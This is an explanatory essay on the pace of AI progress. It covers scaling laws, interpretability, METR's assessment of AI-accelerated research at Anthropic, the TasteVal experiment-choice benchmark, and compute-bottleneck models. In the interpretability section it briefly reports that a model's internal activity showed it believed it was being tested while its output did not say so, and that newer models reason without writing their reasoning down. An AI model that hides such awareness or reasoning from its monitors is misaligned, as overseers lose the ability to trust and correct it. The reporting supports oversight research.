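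AI systems are harder to train for biology than for mathematics because biological hypotheses are harder to test. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and co-authors (2026) contrast mathematics, where checks are nearly free, with biology, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. They want AI systems to review every hypothesis as results come in and record which results bear on which hypotheses, while scientists choose the experiments.

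Unreliable results matter as much as slow ones. The earlier figure of ten yes-or-no tests for a thousand theories holds only if every answer is right. If each answer is wrong one time in five, as can easily happen with living cells, each test provides only about 0.28 bits of information instead of one, and even a scientist who chose the tests perfectly would need about 36 of them. If each test takes a month and depends on the one before, the work takes three years instead of ten months, however fast the scientist thinks.

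## Scaling language models without a theory of why they work

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Its developers can test an idea by training a network and measuring its errors, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. Before training a larger network, they can often forecast how much smaller its errors will be. But they have no agreed explanation of why errors shrink as they do when networks grow, or why the networks become so capable.

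### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributed this to Moore's law, in the loose sense that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a year to finish a project and a fixed amount of computation does best by programming in what people know. Over a longer period, computers become much faster, and methods that can use the extra computation do better.

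Chess is one of Sutton's examples. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching through an enormous number of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program a grandmaster's understanding of the game. Sutton thought researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space or objects, and build in only methods that can discover such ideas.

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had not become less important, because people still had to design the networks and collect the data. For example, designers of image-recognition networks built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. AlphaFold's history supports both men. Its developers built some geometry and chemistry into AlphaFold 2, and AlphaFold 3 did more with less of this built-in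 knowledge.

### The charge of alchemy

At the field's main conference in December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists found useful ways to make glass and medicines while believing false theories. Rahimi thought working this way was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems used in health care. He described engineers whose network's error rate rose from below 25% to almost 100% because someone had changed how the software rounded numbers.

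Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, called the charge insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. He also argued that the demand for theory had done harm, since many researchers gave up on neural networks for over a decade when nobody could prove that training them would work.

LeCun was right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish the beginnings of thermodynamics until 1824. But Carnot's theory set a limit on the efficiency of any possible engine, which nobody could have learned by building more engines.

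One of Rahimi's complaints also proved justified. Batch normalization, a technique engineers were using, rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said that it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise to networks that used the technique, making their signals less stable than those in networks without it, and the noisy networks still trained about as well. The method worked, but the explanation engineers had believed for three years was probably wrong.

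### A formula for the error

Developers use loss to measure how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability p to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that word is −ln p, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens.

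In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model gets bigger and is trained on more text with more compute. When neither text nor compute was a limit, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.5 times bigger but to use only 1.8 times as much text.

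This advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as big but was trained on much less text with the same compute. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training models that were too big on too little text was the one important mistake developers made in settings they otherwise always kept close to the best values.

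Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their measurements in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited network, and the third is the extra loss from having limited text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the terms shrink. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs. For Chinchilla, the published values give

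L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the last two terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much compute. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

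In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI checked the constants by fitting the formula again. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a graph in the paper.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
| Loss for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
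| Loss with ten times more of each | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The original fitting program had stopped before it found the best fit. For Chinchilla's compute, the old constants imply that the best network has about 32 billion parameters and is trained on three trillion tokens. The new constants imply about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. They are more plausible because this is almost exactly what DeepMind trained after estimating the best size in two other ways. They also imply a smaller gain from scaling, with a hundred times more compute reducing the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12.

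### Forecasts without an explanation

Such formulas are good enough for planning expensive projects. OpenAI's engineers forecast GPT-4's final loss before its training finished, using smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Developers know scaling laws in the way that astronomers knew Kepler's rules about orbits before Newton explained them. There is no agreed explanation of the constants in a scaling law, and developers have to measure them again when they change the training text or the design of the network.

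Researchers have proposed several explanations. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan suggested in 2020 that the exponent α depends on d, the number of independent ways the data can vary. A network with N parameters can divide the range of possible data into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If it uses a straight-line approximation in each region, its error is proportional to the square of the region's width. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks as N^(−4/d), and α is 4/d.

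In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed instead that a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often to predict text. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−1−a). After a network has learned the first n skills, the total frequency of the remaining skills is roughly proportional to n^(−a). If bigger networks learn proportionally more skills, the loss falls along a smooth curve even though the network learns each skill all at once. This would explain why a model can suddenly gain an ability while its loss barely changes.

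The two theories make quite different assumptions but predict the same kind of curve, so we cannot use the curve to decide which is right. Sharma and Kaplan's theory is also hard to test on text, because the value of d depends on which fitted exponent we use. It is about 12 with an α of 0.34, and about 53 with the 2020 exponent of 0.076, which came from a formula without E. A good explanation in Deutsch's sense would be harder to adjust than this theory.

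Neither theory predicts which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he writes that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from the "less interpretable process" of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, 2026). This is slightly too strong, since OpenAI had forecast from smaller models how well GPT-4 would do on some programming problems, but nobody had a method that worked for capabilities in general.

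### Looking inside the networks

Even if someone explained the formula, we would still not know how a particular network answers a question. Interpretability, the field that studies this, has produced some explanations. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimates the total while another works out that the last digit is 5. But Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes its research, introduces the subject by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

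The team used to aim for a full understanding of a network by breaking it into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within six to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but the team also had more urgent work, because AI systems had attacked real computers and newer models were solving more problems without writing down their reasoning. The change is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that nobody can ever explain a network. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

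One method that has worked better translates a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstruction fails. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's activity encoded a belief that it was being tested, which its output did not mention. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm the findings by other means. Lindsey's team uses these descriptions for monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

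Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that they misread earlier evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. For example, a well-known neuron in an old image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as such evidence. Cammarata argues that the neuron was detecting a V shape that both share. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

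These estimates are closer than they look. Someone can know what most of the neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections between them produce a proof. Cammarata's result would make it easier to work out how the connections do this, but it would not provide the answer.

### Pinker's doubts about larger models

In the 2022 essay that Aaronson published, Pinker discussed whether larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop making silly mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected many examples. When given a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. He thought huge amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model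 of the world. As an alternative, he mentioned adding different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and logical reasoning. He admitted that his intuitions about what networks like GPT-3 could do had already proved wrong.

Later models stopped making most of those mistakes. Pinker had also written that nobody was using GPT-3 to write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. Within a year, people were using language models for serious work, and the models were making new kinds of mistakes. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. By 2026 language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

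Pinker was therefore wrong if he meant that language models would stay crippled. Whether he was wrong about scale is harder to say, because developers did more than make the models bigger. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Since 2024 this has taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

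The losses that OpenAI published help to separate the two causes. They measure how well each model predicts code from OpenAI's own codebase, so the numbers cannot be compared with Chinchilla's. In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the losses of Anthropic's models, where he is now chief science officer. He also compared both companies' models on an index that combines many capability tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

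| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict code about equally well, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 much more capable. GPT-4.5, a larger model not trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o but not o1. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly found that three of four measures of capability had sped up, mainly because of reasoning models.

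This partly supports Pinker, since more parameters and more text were not enough on their own. But developers got reasoning mostly by training the same kind of network further, and did not have to program in the rules of logic. Pinker may also be right that the networks lack a model of the world. Networks that "at best compensate" for lacking one can still be very capable, as the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law shows.

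Pretraining has since improved again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The set of test code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the result might be an artefact of the measurement. Anthropic's losses, which it measured on other text, fell from 0.313 to 0.279 in the two years to February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 in seven months of 2026. The later rate is more than twice the earlier one, so the acceleration is probably real, though perhaps not sevenfold. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of capability did not speed up as much as OpenAI's loss did.

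### Algorithmic progress

Some of this improvement comes from better methods rather than more compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years.

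Kaplan goes further and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. His company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, less than outsiders had assumed. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³, so these models used at most 170 times as much compute. By the 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only about 6%, and it is hard to believe that this alone explains the difference between Chinchilla and a model that can do research mathematics. But these operation counts cover only a single training run for each model, not the experiments that came before it, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

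A rate of progress can also be misleading, because progress can look exponential relative to one older design and zero relative to another. Suppose the loss of an old design falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and that of a new design falls as C^(−0.06). To match the new design, the old one needs C^1.2 units of compute, which is more by a factor of C^0.2. This factor is about 16 when C is a million and 100 when C is ten billion. If developers keep increasing their compute exponentially, it grows exponentially too, even if nobody has another idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds this pattern in real networks.

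Most methods contributed little compared with the best ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while a later change to its attention mechanism did not reduce it at all.

### Understanding or trial and error

The transformer is a good example of progress through understanding. Older networks read a text one word at a time, and training had to pass corrections back through every word. If each step shrinks a correction to 90% of its size, only about 0.003% of it remains after a hundred words. Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in 1991, and he and Jürgen Schmidhuber later designed a network, the LSTM, that kept corrections from fading so fast. In 2017, the transformer's inventors went further by linking every word directly to every other, which shortened the path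 for corrections and let chips process all the words at once during training.

Theory has also replaced some experiments. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how training settings should change as a network grows. They then found good settings on a network with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, without tuning the large network. The large network did better than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

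Other improvements have come without an explanation. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tried several formulas for one part of the network and found that some worked better. He wrote that he could not explain why, and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Many leading models have since used one of those formulas. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work, such as finding out how much code to include in the training text. The 2022 scaling law came from more than 400 training runs, and no theory had predicted that the earlier advice was wrong.

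Researchers therefore often understand why a method makes training faster or more stable, but they know much less about why the trained network can reason. The explanation claim holds for some of the most important inventions but not for much of what followed. The testing claim holds for all of them, because even the methods with good theories had to work in real training runs.

The claim about pace is harder to judge. A training run is a computation, so faster chips shorten it, and scaling laws let developers replace many large tests with small ones. But some methods help only in large networks, and a small test would not show their benefit. One test of 10²⁵ operations uses as much compute as a thousand tests of 10²², so even AI systems that design experiments well have to choose which ideas to test at large scale.

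## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic

Tests in AI research run on computers, so a developer can run only as many as its research compute allows. Research compute is the compute a developer spends on experiments rather than on training or serving its main models. In 2026 the evaluation group METR examined how much AI systems had sped up AI research at Anthropic.

### One cycle of research

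A research cycle starts with an idea, such as that a language model would learn more if it were trained on the most difficult text last. Someone writes the code, trains one small network with the change and one without it, and compares their losses. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison with larger networks, because some gains disappear as networks get larger. Then the team decides whether to use the change in the next main model.

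Suppose the idea takes one day, the code five, the small run one, the analysis one and the larger run seven, for a total of fifteen days. An AI system that did the thinking, coding and analysis instantly would cut this to eight days, making the cycle almost twice as fast. To go faster still, the developer would need more or better chips, or would have to reach the same decision with less testing.

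Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour, while its compute grew at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit, and one said that experiments already had to wait for compute.

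The researchers expected small experiments to gain the most, since writing the code for one often takes longer than running it. But small experiments can mislead. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 but may not work for GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tried it only on the smaller models might have dropped it. The researchers disagreed about whether AI could choose experiments much better than people do. One thought that people were already good at it and that random variation in the results limited further improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so picking those more often would help a great deal. These are guesses from March 2024 by five people the interviewers already knew.

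### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team did the equivalent of two or three people's full-time work at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

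METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
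| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, which excluded the latest internal models, was about 1.7 years' worth. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

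The figure of 1.4 fits poorly with the main estimate. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration was not real.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The rate of progress rose by 90%, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration within a year.

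Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to exclude "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone who saw all of it might still be unsure.

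The index also has limits that would remain even with full access. It consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about messier work such as deciding which problem to study. Its points have no natural unit, so a company that gains twice as many a year has not necessarily made twice as many discoveries. This was also one of the objections to counting ideas in the research on Moore's law. Finally, the index measures only capability, so it would rise just as fast if nobody at Anthropic could explain why the new methods worked.

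### The August risk report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's statements about its own speed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

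Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI roughly doubling the pace of progress, and with this much uncertainty, 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

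### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026) works out by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to add one point a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while compute still adds one, methods have to add three, so progress in methods has to be three times as fast. If methods used to add two points and compute one, doubling the total would require progress in methods to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

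The second step concerns how researchers find better methods, which takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5.

If research compute stays on its old path, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates today's uplift at perhaps tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. She calls this very uncertain and says substantially more or less is plausible.

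Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12x. This is weak evidence, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial judged their own speed badly. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post published by Redwood Research, had already criticized Anthropic for not saying what question it asked in an earlier staff survey or how long people spent answering.

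### Who paid for the experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI did not lead Anthropic to buy more research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would have. When AI gives researchers more ideas and writes the code to test them, more compute for running the tests becomes worth buying. Karthik Tadepalli takes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

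software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this formula, the benefit of one more chip is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55. Suppose a company already has the right amount of research compute, and AI then multiplies its labour by K. Each extra chip is now worth more than it costs, and this remains true until the company has K times as much compute. Software progress then rises by a factor of

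K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

The two columns below show what it takes to double software progress with and without the extra compute.

| | Research compute unchanged | Research compute grows with labour |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in labour needed | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Factor from labour | 2 | 1.46 |
| Factor from research compute | 1 | 1.37 |
| Labour's share of the speed-up | 100% | 55% |

The factors multiply to give two, so the shares use logarithms. Tadepalli applies the same split to METR's figure. AI labour accounts for 55% of the 80%, or 44% of the whole acceleration, and research compute accounts for another 36% of the whole. The other 20% is unexplained. The same reasoning would make Cotra's numbers much smaller. If research compute grew along with labour, tripling progress would take three times as much labour instead of nine times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

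The argument relies on each extra chip costing the same as the last. In practice, Anthropic may have to take chips away from training or from paying customers, with each further chip coming from a more valuable use. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's answer. For AI labour to deserve 80% of the joint credit, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. A company whose labour had quadrupled would then have bought only about 1.5 times as much research compute, instead of the fourfold increase it would want at constant prices. Tadepalli doubts this, because leading AI companies think about how to allocate compute all the time.

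There is some evidence that the extra experiments took place. One employee whom METR interviewed described people who "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another said they were no longer held back by code, only by ideas and compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that this spending has been growing about fourfold a year, but the total includes training and serving customers. Research compute was presumably growing before October 2025 too, so it can explain an acceleration only if it began to grow faster. Tadepalli infers that it did from what a sensible company would do, but the published evidence does not confirm it.

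METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the compute, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for working out what would slow the company down. Even if Claude kept improving, a limit on research compute would remove the part of the speed-up that comes from extra experiments. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports such limits.

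On either account, the number of tests Anthropic could run within a year depended mostly on how many chips it could afford or divert from other uses. That limit is much looser than the one on a drug trial, but it tightens over several years because somebody has to build the chips and data centres.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's models, which may overrate or underrate what similar models contribute, and that would make the figure too high or too low. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

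Even if the share is accurate, we can't work out from it how much faster the research goes. If people led as much work as before and Claude's 26% came on top, the total would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as large. For the total to be ten times as large, as Cotra's estimate would suggest, people would have to lead 7.4 times as much work as they could without AI. This is possible, because Claude also writes code for projects that people lead. For a twofold or threefold uplift, they would have to lead only 1.5 to 2.2 times as much, which is easier to believe.

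Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share did rise very quickly in six months, but the work AI takes over last may well be the hardest to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that it cannot yet do so.

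### Choosing better experiments

A developer with limited research compute can also make progress by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI systems choose experiments on eight research tasks, which they kept secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They published one example task that they did not use in the evaluation. The goal is to select 500 million tokens of training text, from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, that will give a small network the lowest loss.

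The system under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs it on a single chip. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task.

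The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This is equivalent to getting as far in about 17 hours as the expert got in 40. In the fifteen-day cycle described earlier, the same efficiency would cut the eight days of runs to about three and a half. If the rest of the work took no time, the cycle would then be more than four times as fast, instead of almost twice as fast. Better judgement can therefore replace some tests, which is the second objection to the pace claim.

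But these tasks favour fast learners. Scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, and nobody has to decide which problem is worth studying. In another version, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, so models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts had not faced the same difficulty. But real research is more like the harder version.

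The models' speed has also improved much more than the quality of their final results. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much of the 40 hours they used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Reaching a known level of performance sooner saves compute, but a self-sustaining acceleration would also require results beyond that level.

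Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the published literature. None contained a new component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. But none of the experts' submissions contained one either, and tasks that people can do well in 40 hours of chip time may not require a new component.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began writing down numerical predictions and rules for stopping a run early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the interval runs from a fall of 14% to a rise of 118%, so the extra thinking may not have affected efficiency.

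A system that could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments, given earlier results from the same attempts. They measured errors relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21 because scores vary randomly between runs. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it in October 2030. Even then, the developer would have to run some experiments to check whether the predictions still held for new kinds of methods.

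### Whether the speed-up will continue

Better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. If the first advance took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the later advances together would take another six months. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. She gives this as her own opinion, not METR's, and says it points to a much earlier date than most researchers outside the companies have forecast.

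The result surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is a good reason to take fast scenarios more seriously, but also to distrust any forecast that depends on knowing exactly how AI labour turns into progress. For example, in Cotra's own steps, the uplift needed at the start is either four to nine or two to three, depending on whether research compute grew with labour. Each new improvement also takes more work to find than the last.

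The published estimate describes the average pace over one year. It is consistent with a rate that doubled once and will stay there, and with a rate that is still rising. If the rate stays doubled, progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace takes about five. The forecast of superintelligence within a year depends on the rate still rising.

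## Models that forecast the speed of AI progress

Whether the rate keeps rising depends largely on how much research speeds up when a developer has far more thinking available but no more chips. Economists use a formula in which one number represents how well thinking can replace experiments. A thousand times more thinking barely doubles the pace of research under one plausible value of that number, but makes research hundreds of times faster under another.

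### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a standard equation in the economics of ideas:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, meaning how much AI work the developer gets from a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. F is research effort, which combines research compute K with cognitive labour L, the thinking that people or AI systems do. The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. If φ is below 1, constant effort produces slower and slower percentage growth, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

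The two inputs combine as

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a developer can make up for a shortage of compute with enough thinking. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input caps research effort, however much there is of the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Cotra and Greenblatt used for Anthropic.

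Suppose the weights are equal and a developer starts with one unit of each input. It then gets a thousand times more labour and no more compute. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/1000) ≈ 2.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
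| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

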